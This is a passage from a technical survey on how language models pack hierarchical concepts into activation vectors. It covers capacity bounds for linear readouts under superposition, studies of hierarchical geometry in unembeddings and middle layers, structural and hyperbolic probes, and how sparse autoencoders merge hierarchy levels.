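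The calculation for single paths carries over to such texts. Fix a text with k active concepts and then draw the directions at random. With k in place of h, the chance that a given reading is wrong is at most e^(−d/(8k)). There are n concepts to read, so the expected number of wrong readings is less than 1 when

d > 8k ln n.

The factor is 8 instead of 16 because this estimate covers one text at a time, while the earlier one covered all n paths at once. With a million concepts and a width of 4,096, the limit is k = 37. Hoeffding's inequality makes this limit conservative. Under a normal approximation, the expected number of wrong readings at k = 37 is only about 0.07.

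Several recent papers prove results of this kind. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a version that includes the permitted probability of failure, δ. Without noise and with an error of at most 1/2, a width of 8k ln(2m/δ) is enough for k active features out of m. For a million features, a width of 4,096 and δ = 1%, this allows 26 active features. Vompa also simulated readouts with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and widths from 64 to 512. When failures were rare, their frequency closely matched the normal approximation.

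*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ReLU readout can identify up to about d/log n active features with high probability if the features' directions, random or not, overlap little and cover the space evenly. For the readout to work on every combination of active features, the number has to fall to about √(d/log n) for random directions, or about √d for equiangular tight frames, which are arrangements in which all pairs of directions overlap equally strongly.

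A threshold of 1/2 isn't the best choice. Inactive concepts vastly outnumber active ones, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, and a higher threshold is better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate that with the best threshold, random directions need a width of about

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

For a million features and a width of 4,096, this raises k from 37 to 61, with a threshold of about 0.65. At k = 61, a threshold of 1/2 would produce about 20 false alarms per text. The formula is exact to leading order for large k. At clearly smaller widths, some readings are almost certain to be wrong, whatever threshold the readouts share.

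### What depth uses up

In a hierarchy, k includes the active concepts at every level. The table shows the effect at a width of 4,096 with a threshold of 1/2. Each tree has about a million leaves, and only the number of levels changes.

| Children per node | Levels below the root | Concepts below the root | Active concepts k | Complete topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 37 | 37 |
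| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001,000 | 37 | 18 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,010,100 | 37 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,111,110 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,097,150 | 35 | 1 |

The same vector that can hold 37 unrelated concepts from a flat list can hold only six complete paths in a tree with six levels. In a binary tree with 20 levels, it could not hold a second path. The total number of concepts matters far less, because the limit depends on it only logarithmically. With a trillion concepts in a flat list, the vector can still hold 18 at once.

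These figures assume random directions, equal strengths and topics without shared ancestors. The last assumption makes little difference for unrelated topics. Six random leaves of the tree with ten children per node have an average of 34.5 distinct concepts on their paths, instead of 36, because most shared ancestors are near the top. Related topics activate far fewer concepts. For example, six breeds of dog with the same parent activate only eleven, five shared and six specific.

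This saving depends on how the model represents a shared ancestor. If "dog" has strength 1 however many breeds the text mentions, the count of eleven is right. If the strengths add up, each of the five shared concepts has strength 6. The sum of the squared strengths is then 5 × 36 + 6 = 186, which raises the standard deviation of the interference to 0.21. At a threshold of 1/2, about 10,000 of the million inactive concepts would seem to be present.

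### Combinations that a tree allows

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues relies on texts that combine any k features, but a tree rules out most combinations because, for example, any text about terriers is also about dogs. For the tree with ten children per node and six levels, there are about 78,000³⁶ ways to choose 36 concepts freely, but only about 8³⁶ ways to choose six leaves and add their ancestors.

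This helps even with linear readouts. If P combinations are possible, the expected number of errors over all of them is less than 1 when d > 8k ln(Pn). For this tree, the formula gives 3,923 dimensions for all pairs of topics and 7,715 for all sets of three, so a width of 4,096 can guarantee correct readings for any two topics. The width still grows roughly with the square of the number of topics, t. If the strengths of shared ancestors add up, the vector for a text is a sum of t fixed vectors, one for each leaf. The lower bound then applies to the leaves with t in place of k, so some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

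Nonlinear decoders can benefit more. In *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008) studied the wavelet coefficients of signals and images, which describe coarse and then progressively finer detail. The large coefficients of a smooth signal with a few jumps tend to form a connected subtree that includes the root. A binary tree of any size has fewer than 4ᵏ such subtrees with k nodes, so the number of possibilities per active coefficient doesn't depend on the size of the tree. Baraniuk and colleagues prove that a number of measurements proportional to k, instead of k log(m/k), is therefore enough to recover the signal, even with some noise.

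Their decoder slightly modifies a standard algorithm, which repeatedly estimates all the coefficients, keeps the k largest and corrects the estimate. The modified version keeps the best connected subtree instead. In one example, it recovered a signal with 1,024 values from 80 random measurements more accurately than the standard methods did.

A simpler decoder shows where the saving in a concept hierarchy comes from. It reads the ten top-level concepts first, then reads only the children of concepts it has found active. A false alarm for "terrier" therefore matters only if "dog" is also active. With t topics, the decoder makes 10 + 50t readings instead of more than a million, so it has far fewer chances of an error. By the same calculation as before, a width of 4,096 is enough for 13 topics. Each step is a linear readout, but deciding whether a specific concept is active takes several of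 them, so no single probe with a threshold can replace the procedure.

The next table compares these limits for the tree with 1,111,110 concepts at a width of 4,096. The basis pursuit figure assumes that typical texts need about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. Li and colleagues cite this formula from work by David Donoho and Jared Tanner, and it holds for large problems without noise.

| Decoder | Texts | Active concepts | Topics with six levels |
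|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, threshold 1/2 | every combination of k concepts | 4 | 0 |
| Linear, threshold 1/2 | every combination of topics | 12 | 2 |
| Linear, threshold 1/2 | typical | 36 | 6 |
| Linear, best threshold | typical | 61 | 10 |
| Top-down | typical | 78 | 13 |
| Basis pursuit | typical | about 240 | about 40 |

The linear and top-down figures, except the one for the best threshold, are guarantees derived from conservative inequalities, so random directions can do somewhat better, and trained directions could do better still.

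### Concepts that occur together

Random directions don't reflect which concepts tend to appear in the same text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The lists covered the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each word counted as a feature that was present or absent, so the features were known and had realistic correlations.

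Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when concepts often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" strengthens the reading for "Christmas". In some of the trained networks, related words formed clusters and the months formed a circle. The clusters were distinct at a width of 200 and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored them at 800.

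The covariance of the features is a table of how much each pair varies together. If its rank is no higher than the model's width, a linear map can rebuild every feature exactly, and the interference in each reading is proportional to the signal. This solution also uses smaller weights, because the total squared length of its feature directions equals the width, whereas separating features by filtering out interference requires a length of about 1 for each feature.

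The tree with seven nodes satisfies this condition. If every text is about one of the four animals at the bottom, the signal for "mammal" is just the sum of the signals for "dog" and "cat", so the general concepts add nothing to the rank. Four dimensions are enough for all seven concepts. In the solution with the smallest weights, a text about a dog produces a reading for "mammal" of

10/21 + 6/21 + 5/21 = 1,

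where the three terms come from the directions for "mammal", "animal" and "dog". More than half of the reading is interference. For a text about an owl, the contributions of "animal", "bird" and "owl" are 6/21, −4/21 and −2/21, which add up to zero.

This exact saving is modest in large trees. General concepts make up about half of a binary tree but only a tenth of a tree with ten children per node, and the number of leaves still far exceeds the width. A larger saving requires the leaves to follow a few common patterns. They do to some extent in real text, and Prieto and colleagues rely on the covariance being approximately low-rank.

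Unusual combinations of concepts are harder to read accurately. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the usual overlap with "December" doesn't help. In the small tree, suppose a text about a dog and a duck activates "animal" only once. The reading for "mammal" drops to 15/21, or 0.71, because the contributions from the bird branch cancel part of the signal. A threshold of 1/2 still gives the right answer, but with a smaller margin. Elhage and colleagues had already seen some correlated features in their toy models merge into one and become indistinguishable.

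Training can also leave features unrepresented when the width is too small. *Emergent phases of superposition* puts the critical width in the toy model at about E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. This has the same form as the limit for compressed sensing. When some features are more common than others, the model loses the rare ones first. A concept can't be more common than its ancestors, so a language model that behaved this way would tend to lose the most specific concepts first. But the toy model treats features as independent, so it doesn't test this prediction for hierarchies.

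### Weaker signals for specific concepts

A model could also use smaller strengths for deeper levels. Suppose each level of a six-level tree has 0.8 times the strength of the one above. The squared strengths on a path then add up to 2.6 instead of 6, so each topic causes less interference. At a width of 4,096, linear readouts can recover the top-level concepts of 14 topics at once. But the deepest concepts have a strength of only 0.33, and linear readouts can recover them only when a single topic is active. With equal strengths, linear readouts can recover the concepts at every level for six topics at once.

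A decoder can avoid this trade-off by reading the top level, subtracting the directions of the concepts it found, and then reading the next level with less interference. At each step, the remaining squared strengths on a path total at most 2.6 times the squared strength of the current level. All six levels are then readable for 14 topics, and adding more levels hardly lowers this number.

Noise sets the limit instead. According to Vompa, the variances of noise and interference add, so both use up the same tolerance for error. With a ratio of 0.8, a concept at level 20 has a strength of 0.014, so its threshold is 0.007. Any disturbance of that size could hide it, including one from directions the decoder hasn't accounted for. An error near the top also makes every later step worse, because the decoder subtracts the wrong direction.

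### Estimates for real models

Some published estimates of capacity count nearly perpendicular directions, and the count depends heavily on how much overlap we allow. At a width of d = 4,096, the random construction guarantees e^(dμ²/4) directions with all overlaps below μ. This is 28,000 for μ = 0.10, ten billion for μ = 0.15 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.20.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to measure the permitted overlap in trained models. Guha computes the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before a model's first layer, and adds two standard deviations to the mean. The dozens of open models tested fell into two groups. In one group, the value was above 0.2, and the embeddings were often far from perpendicular on average. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.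 In the other group, whose models are mostly wider, the value was below 0.1.

At 0.09, the random construction guarantees only about 4,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 that can be exactly perpendicular. Guha observes that trained models pack their embeddings much more tightly than the usual formula predicts, and replaces the number of directions in the formula with the ratio of directions to dimensions. This reduced the formula's error by a factor of about 100. Guha also reports that larger models tend to have smaller overlaps than the highest capacity would require, but does not establish why.

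Guha's argument is weakest where it infers capacity from typical overlaps. In a space of width d, the cosine similarities of random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, however many directions there are. At a width of 4,096, two standard deviations are about 0.03. A typical direction's largest overlap does grow with the number of directions, from about 0.08 among a million others to about 0.11 among a trillion. We can therefore use Guha's measure to study how a model arranges its tokens, but not to determine how many other features share the space. Guha calls the cutoff a heuristic and treats the extension from embeddings to features as a hypothesis.

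A count of directions also leaves out how many can be active at once. If all overlaps are as large as 0.09, six active concepts whose overlaps have the same sign add 0.54 to a reading. Estimates for the same width therefore range from a handful of concepts active at the same time to an extremely large number available in total.

Width affects both measures more than the number of concepts does. Among ten trillion random directions at a width of 8,192, a typical direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.08. Among only 100,000 random directions at a width of 768, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2, it is about 0.16.

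### How much room the digits leave

Precision sets a limit that holds for every decoder. Shi and colleagues give the general formula. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish values only if they are at least δ apart, then d coordinates can carry at most

d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

bits. At a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per coordinate, the upper limit is 65,536 bits. Specifying 36 arbitrary concepts out of 1.1 million takes about 585 bits, and specifying six leaves of the tree takes 110, since their ancestors follow automatically. By this count, the vector could hold about 7,600 arbitrary concepts at once. Even with a single bit per coordinate, it could hold about 300, eight times as many as linear readouts with a threshold of 1/2 can recover in a typical text.

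For sums of random directions with equal strengths, rounding also limits these readouts much less than interference does. A sum of 36 such directions has a length of about 6. Rounding its coordinates to bfloat16 moves it by less than 0.03, so no reading changes by more than that, while interference has a standard deviation of 0.09.

Precision becomes the main limit when the encoding packs concepts into very few coordinates. Li and colleagues describe a code that needs only 2k of them, however many concepts there are. Number the concepts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let S be the set of active ones. The code stores the coefficients of the polynomial

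(y − s₁)²(y − s₂)² … (y − sₖ)²,

where s₁ to sₖ are the numbers in S. At y = i, the polynomial is zero if concept i is active and at least 1 if it isn't. Its value at a fixed point is a linear function of the coefficients, so one probe and a threshold can read each concept without error, for every combination. Since the code isn't a sum of feature directions, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't apply. With 36 active concepts out of a million, 72 coordinates are enough, but the coefficients can be as large as 10⁴³². The largest number that the usual 64-bit format can store is about 10³⁰⁸.

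## How do trained language models arrange hierarchical concepts?

Random directions give a useful estimate of how much a vector could hold, but training may arrange concepts quite differently. Researchers have looked for hierarchies in language models mainly in the fixed vectors that stand for tokens at the output and in the activation vectors of the layers before it.

### Right angles between levels

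A language model has a fixed vector, called the unembedding vector, for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the inner product of the last layer's activation vector with each unembedding vector. These inner products, called logits, determine the probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second.

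In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that adding the vector for the concept "animal" to the activation vector make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of "dog" and "cat". Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the animal vector. All other words must also share a single value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. A word's inner product with the animal vector is therefore an exact linear readout of whether it is an animal word.

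The angle between two such vectors isn't well defined yet, because we could stretch the activation vectors along some direction and shrink the unembedding vectors to match without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are perpendicular. They call the inner product in these coordinates the causal inner product. In practice they estimate it by whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from each unembedding vector and rescales the results so that they have the same variance in every direction.

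Let a be the vector for animal and m the vector for mammal, each scaled so that its squared length equals the reading of its members. Park and colleagues prove that in these coordinates

a·(m − a) = 0,

so the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent. It is also at right angles to the next step down, from mammal to dog. Squared distances along a path therefore add up, as they do in the Pythagorean embedding. The steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird don't have to be perpendicular to each other. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides whose corners are the vectors of the alternatives. With three alternatives it is a triangle.

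Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet that had at least 50 words in that vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have nearly equal values and differ from other words. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for a concept's words and 0 for others, the remaining 30% had values near 1 for most noun concepts, and random words had values near 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely similar.

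They also calculated the effect of moving the activation vector from "plant" towards "animal". The logits of animal words rose by 5.1 on average relative to those of plant words, which multiplies their odds by about 170. The logit difference between mammal and reptile words hardly changed on average (−0.06), but for single pairs of words the change had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to more than triple the odds one way or the other. These numbers depend only on the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, so they are the same for every text and don't show how the model processes a sentence about animals.

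### Would meaningless categories look the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles and polytopes are trivial in high-dimensional spaces and also appear where they shouldn't. In its experiments, the same pattern appeared for categories filled with random objects and for animal categories in an untrained unembedding matrix. The vectors for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, even though the two emotions are opposites.

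A short calculation shows why random categories pass the test. Suppose a parent category has N words whose vectors are all perpendicular, each with squared length D, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Every word's vector then has an inner product of D/N with the parent's vector. A child's vector is the average of some of these word vectors, so its inner product with the parent's vector is also D/N, as is the parent's squared length. The child's vector minus the parent's therefore has an inner product of zero with the parent's vector, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent whatever the words mean.

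Whitening makes this situation likely because it fixes the total overlap in the vocabulary. If all token vectors have the same length, the root mean square cosine between them is 1/√2048, or 0.022, for any matrix, trained or random. Training can only change which words overlap. Park and colleagues also found that the right angles disappeared without whitening.

They raise a version of this objection in their paper and partly answer it with a control. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the steps stayed perpendicular, as the calculation predicts. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample no longer lay entirely inside its parent's. For perpendicular word vectors, the expected cosine is then −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.14 if it has five times as many. The cosine fell to around −0.2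 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero for the real ones. This makes sense if the words in a real category share a component that doesn't depend on which words are sampled.

The held-out words are better evidence than the right angles between parents and steps, which random categories can reproduce. A vector estimated from 70% of a random category contains no information about the other 30%, and the readings of held-out words did fall to about 0 after shuffling. Similarity between siblings also depends on meaning. Concepts with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, had clearly similar vectors in Gemma, but their vectors were nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

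The polytopes remain weak evidence because nearly any set of categories would form them. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions up to 2,049 points can form the corresponding higher-dimensional shape. The finding that joy and sadness are perpendicular doesn't count much against Park and colleagues' theory. In that theory, a word outside a category should have a value of 0 for that category, not a negative value, and the contrast between joy and sadness is the difference between their vectors. But the finding doesn't support the theory either, because unrelated categories can also be perpendicular.

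Even the right angles among real categories are partly automatic. If a parent category contains exactly its children's words, its average vector is a weighted average of theirs. The differences between the children's averages and the parent's, weighted the same way, then sum to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent's average. The inner products for individual children can still differ from zero by varying amounts.

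### Word statistics as an explanation

Nava and Wyart offer a reason why this geometry appears at all. They begin with word2vec, an older method that computes a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Its input is essentially a table that compares how often two words i and j occur close together, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

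The d-dimensional word vectors come from the d strongest eigenvectors of this table. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every word.

Nava and Wyart assume that Mᵢⱼ is positive, depends only on the distance between words i and j in the WordNet tree, and falls as that distance grows. On average, the data fit this assumption well. Their fitted curve falls to about 29% of its previous value with each additional edge.

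Swapping the mammal and bird branches of the seven-node tree preserves all distances, so the table stays the same. Some eigenvectors therefore have the same value for all nodes on a level, while each of the others belongs to one branching point and has opposite values on its two sides and zero everywhere else. Nava and Wyart prove for binary trees that the main pattern for a split near the root is at least as strong as the main pattern for any split further down.

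With the fitted rate of decay, the strongest pattern in the seven-node tree has the same sign for every node and a strength of 1.77 (in units of a word's entry with itself). The contrast between the mammal and bird branches is next at 1.38, followed by the contrasts between dog and cat and between owl and duck at 0.92 each. Vectors with only two dimensions would keep the difference between mammals and birds but lose the difference between dogs and cats. For word2vec, the theory thus predicts that a hierarchy loses its finest distinctions first when the width is too small. Nava and Wyart used 2,048 dimensions throughout, so they didn't test this by reducing the width.

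The researchers tested the predicted patterns on trees with fifteen nodes, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each root word. For every tree, they compared the space spanned by the k strongest predicted patterns with that spanned by the k strongest observed ones. The two spaces matched much more closely than they did for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in Gemma's unembedding vectors. Unlike the right angles, the match held for Gemma with and without whitening.

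Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' test, including the separate 70% samples, on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. Even without noise, the steps were nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the parents. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce these angles, and a model doesn't need a special mechanism to keep the levels of a hierarchy separate.

This doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry arose this way. The theorems cover word2vec-type vectors, and Nava and Wyart leave open whether they extend to transformer training. They also excluded ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context. Their results, like those of Park and colleagues, concern the fixed vectors of single tokens, so they don't show how a hierarchy is arranged in a model's activation vectors as it processes text.

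### Hierarchies in the middle layers

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* studies this question, including for names that span several tokens. Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", an earlier layer has an activation vector for "Tokyo" and a later layer has one for "Japan". The researchers approximated the model's computation of the second vector from the first with a linear map. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the earlier layer that represents "part of Japan". To identify the parent of a new place, they took the inner product of its vector with each candidate's direction and picked the candidate with the largest value.

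They tested four models on five hierarchies: locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. The location tree has 27,971 places at the bottom, under 263 countries and territories, 22 regions and 5 continents. They kept only facts that a model got right in a multiple-choice test. They fitted and tested the maps on different branches, for example fitting the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

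The table shows two percentages for each model and hierarchy. The first is how often the readout found the right parent. The second is how often the model's answer changed when the researchers subtracted the direction for the true parent and added the direction for another.

| Model | Width | Locations | Topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
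| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

Two controls strongly support these results. When the researchers shuffled the correct parents among items at the same depth, accuracy fell from 74–84% to below 2%, so the readout does more than distinguish general from specific concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real directions changed the model's answer in 56% of cases, while random directions of the same length changed it in 0.14%.

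A model may not use the same direction from which a parent can be read. In Qwen3 14B, the readout found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but editing along these directions changed the answer for only 12%. Each level also has its own readout, so results across levels are sometimes inconsistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readouts placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and, one level up, in Eastern Asia.

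The useful information took up only part of the space. For Llama 3.1 8B, both measures peaked when the maps kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, although the researchers found this range by trying different values on the test data. The dimensions that mattered for editing differed between domains. Replacing the separate maps with a single map for all domains and levels lowered accuracy from 75% to 66% and success at editing from 56% to 36%. Separate subspaces would reduce the interference between, say, a person and a place in the same sentence. But a width of 4,096 has room for only 16 subspaces of 250 dimensions that don't overlap, so a model with many more domains would have to let some of them share dimensions.

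Another experiment tested whether an edit carries over to higher levels. The researchers made many edits to locations in Llama 3.1 8B, such as moving Tokyo from Japan to France, and then asked the model separately about each location's country, region and continent. The new country scored above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and continent stayed correct in 85% of cases.

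This is roughly what we would expect if a place's vector contains a component for each of its ancestors. Replacing Japan's direction with France's then also replaces Asia's with Europe's. The continent changed about twice as often as the country, so many edits moved a place to the right continent without making the model prefer the intended country. Because the results are totals over separate questions, they don't show that an edit rewrote the whole path for any particular place.

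The researchers also compared the shapes formed by the concepts' directions in the five domains. They used persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops appear as points are connected over greater distances. The average difference between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a comparison set of random vectors or ordinary text. This suggests that the domains are organized similarly overall, but persistent homology doesn't record which concept is where, so it can't confirm that they form trees.

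### Probes for tree distance

A different line of research asks whether distances between activation vectors match distances in a tree. It began with grammar. A dependency tree connects each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for such trees in 2019. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, the probe is a single matrix B, trained so that for any two words of a sentence with activation vectors x and y,

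‖Bx − By‖²

is close to the number of edges between them. The same matrix has to work for all sentences. The square is what makes an exact match possible, since squared distances can reproduce any tree.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this probe, training one for each layer of a language model and projecting the activation vectors to 64 dimensions. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that such probes do worse on linked words that are far apart in the sentence, and that deeper layers are better at these long links. This isn't evidence that deep trees cause trouble, because the distance between linked words isn't the same as depth in the tree.

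Results for trees of concepts are mixed. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) trained probes to predict WordNet distances between nouns or verbs in a sentence, and used randomly generated trees to check how much a probe could memorize. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the strong geometric relation between a word and its more general term holds only when both occur in the same sentence. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) couldn't recover WordNet's structure with linear maps, switched to a small neural network, and concluded that the models encode meaning in non-linear subspaces.

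That conclusion is too strong, because linear readouts can work even when distances don't match. Leaves on a circle, for example, have working readouts but badly distorted distances. The readouts for countries and professions in the middle layers are linear too. Results from small neural networks can also be misleading. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* describes a network that had to decide whether one word is a more general term for another. It was right in more than 90% of cases when its training had included the more specific word, but in fewer than 60%, close to chance, when both words were new, so much of what it had learned was evidently about individual words.

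Newer results are more favourable to linear maps. According to Nava and Wyart, a 2026 paper by Pierre Orhan and colleagues shows that linear transformations of activations can recover WordNet distances. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) finds a linear subspace in which the distance between two entities shows whether they are related and the direction shows how. It tests structures described in the prompt, which the model can't have memorized in training. The method works only for structures that fit into flat space, so it can't represent relations in which many items connect to many others.

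*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* notes that distance is symmetric. Even a perfect correlation between tree distance and distance in the model would therefore show that related concepts are close together, but not whether a concept's distance from the centre encodes how general it is.

### Hyperbolic probes

If models arrange trees hyperbolically, a probe that measures hyperbolic distance should beat a Euclidean one. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) tested both on dependency trees, using the seventh layer of BERT. The hyperbolic probe, which maps activation vectors into the Poincaré ball, recovered 83.7% of the links between words, while a linear Euclidean probe recovered 79.9%.

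But the map into the ball is non-linear, which gives the hyperbolic probe an advantage unrelated to curvature. Euclidean probes with two linear maps and a non-linear step between them recovered 84.0% to 84.5% of the links. Their correlation with the true tree distances, 0.88, also matched the hyperbolic probe's. Curvature therefore added nothing beyond a standard non-linear step. A two-dimensional Euclidean probe recovered only 24.3% of the links, so low-dimensional probes are still a poor way to look for trees in flat space. Park and colleagues also found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in their models.

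A newer hyperbolic probe did outperform its Euclidean counterpart, but on a different task. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to arrange a model's activation vectors in a 128-dimensional Poincaré ball according to how uncertain the model was about the next token. While the model solved mathematical problems, they nudged it towards greater certainty at its most uncertain tokens. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and test, by 0.08 to 1.07 percentage points. A Euclidean probe trained the same way gave no improvement on average. On a larger set of 5,000 problems, the hyperbolic method corrected 134 answers but introduced 86 new errors. However, the probe was trained on a single scale from certain to uncertain, so its success doesn't show that the model stores a tree of concepts in hyperbolic form.

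### How close the tests come to the limits

None of these studies observed a model running out of room because a hierarchy was too deep, but their hierarchies were too small to make this likely.

Park and colleagues' theory requires exact readings, and a model can give exact readings for no more separate categories than it has dimensions. They tested 957 concepts, counting nouns and verbs together, in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. The location tree has 27,971 places, but these serve only as inputs. The readouts classify them by their ancestors, and there are 290 ancestors below the root. All five hierarchies together have 699 such parent concepts, and the narrowest of the four models has 3,072 dimensions. In both studies, every concept with a readout could have had its own dimension, so neither study shows how a model fits more concepts than dimensions into a vector.

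The trees are also shallow. Nava and Wyart's main tests stop at a depth of 3, the location tree has a depth of 4, and the part of WordNet that Park and colleagues show in detail goes four levels below "animal". If each text is about a single place, random directions would need about 655 dimensions to give every concept in the location tree a working linear readout. With 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation allows about 10²⁷ places in four levels. In a binary tree, depth would become a constraint at about 18 levels.

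The prompts also name only one item at a time. At a width of 4,096, linear readouts of random directions should recover about 12 places from the location tree in a typical text. A real model has less room because the same vector also carries grammar, word position and other information. To detect an effect of depth, an experiment would need to arrange the same number of specific concepts in trees of different depths and mention several of them in each text.

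The differences between models and domains don't suggest that the models lack room for the concepts either. Editing worked worst for research topics in three of the four models and tied for worst in the fourth, although the topic tree is as deep as the location tree and has only a sixth as many concepts at its lowest level. Qwen3 14B, the widest of the four models, was on average the hardest to edit.

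## Do sparse autoencoders recover the levels of a hierarchy?

Researchers needed examples of places they already knew were in Japan to find a direction for "part of Japan". When we don't know which concepts a model represents, we need a method that works without labels. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list learned in training.

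An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of strengths,

z = ReLU(Ex + e),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

x̂ = Dz + c.

The columns of D are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. A latent is one direction with its strength zᵢ. Each row of E is a linear probe, so a latent fires (zᵢ > 0) when its probe's readout passes a threshold. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation vector has coordinates. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B include sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

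Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

over many activation vectors. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is small when only a few latents fire, and λ sets its weight. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A Top-K SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each vector and sets the others to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to the average over a batch of vectors.

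### Why merging two levels pays

Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a direction d, which are perpendicular and have length 1. "Dog" is never active without "animal", so there are three possible vectors: 0 for a text without animals, a for a text about some other animal, and a + d for a text about a dog. An SAE with two latents can rebuild all three perfectly in two ways:

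- **Separate levels.** The dictionary contains a and d. A text about a dog needs both latents, each at strength 1.
- **Merged levels.** The dictionary contains a and a + d. A text about a dog needs only the second latent. The encoder keeps the first one silent by using a − d as its probe, which reads 1 on a and 0 on a + d.

Let p be the probability that a text is about an animal other than a dog, and q the probability that it is about a dog. Leaving out the factor λ, the average penalty is p + 2q with separate levels and p + q with merged ones. If p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the penalties are 0.30 and 0.25. Some SAEs require every dictionary direction to have length 1. The merged direction is then (a + d)/√2 and needs a strength of √2, so the merged penalty rises to p + √2·q, or about 0.27, which is still lower than the 0.30 for separate levels.

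Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that a smooth path leads from one solution to the other. They use a − δd as the probe for the first latent and d + δa as the direction of the second, and increase δ from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect at every point, while the penalty, p + (2 − δ)q, falls steadily. Training can therefore reach the merged solution without making the reconstruction worse.

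The incentive to merge latents grows with depth. For a single topic in a tree with h levels, separate latents have a total strength of h, while one merged latent of length 1 has a strength of √h. Merging reduces the penalty by 29% with two levels and by 59% with six. A limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect. With 40 active latents, an SAE can describe six complete six-level topics if the levels are separate, and 40 if they are merged.

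In a completely merged dictionary, the latent for "animal" fires only on texts about animals in general, and no latent fires on all texts about animals. The merged directions for dogs, cats and owls all still contain the animal direction a, but someone who inspects one latent at a time won't find it.

### Absorption and splitting

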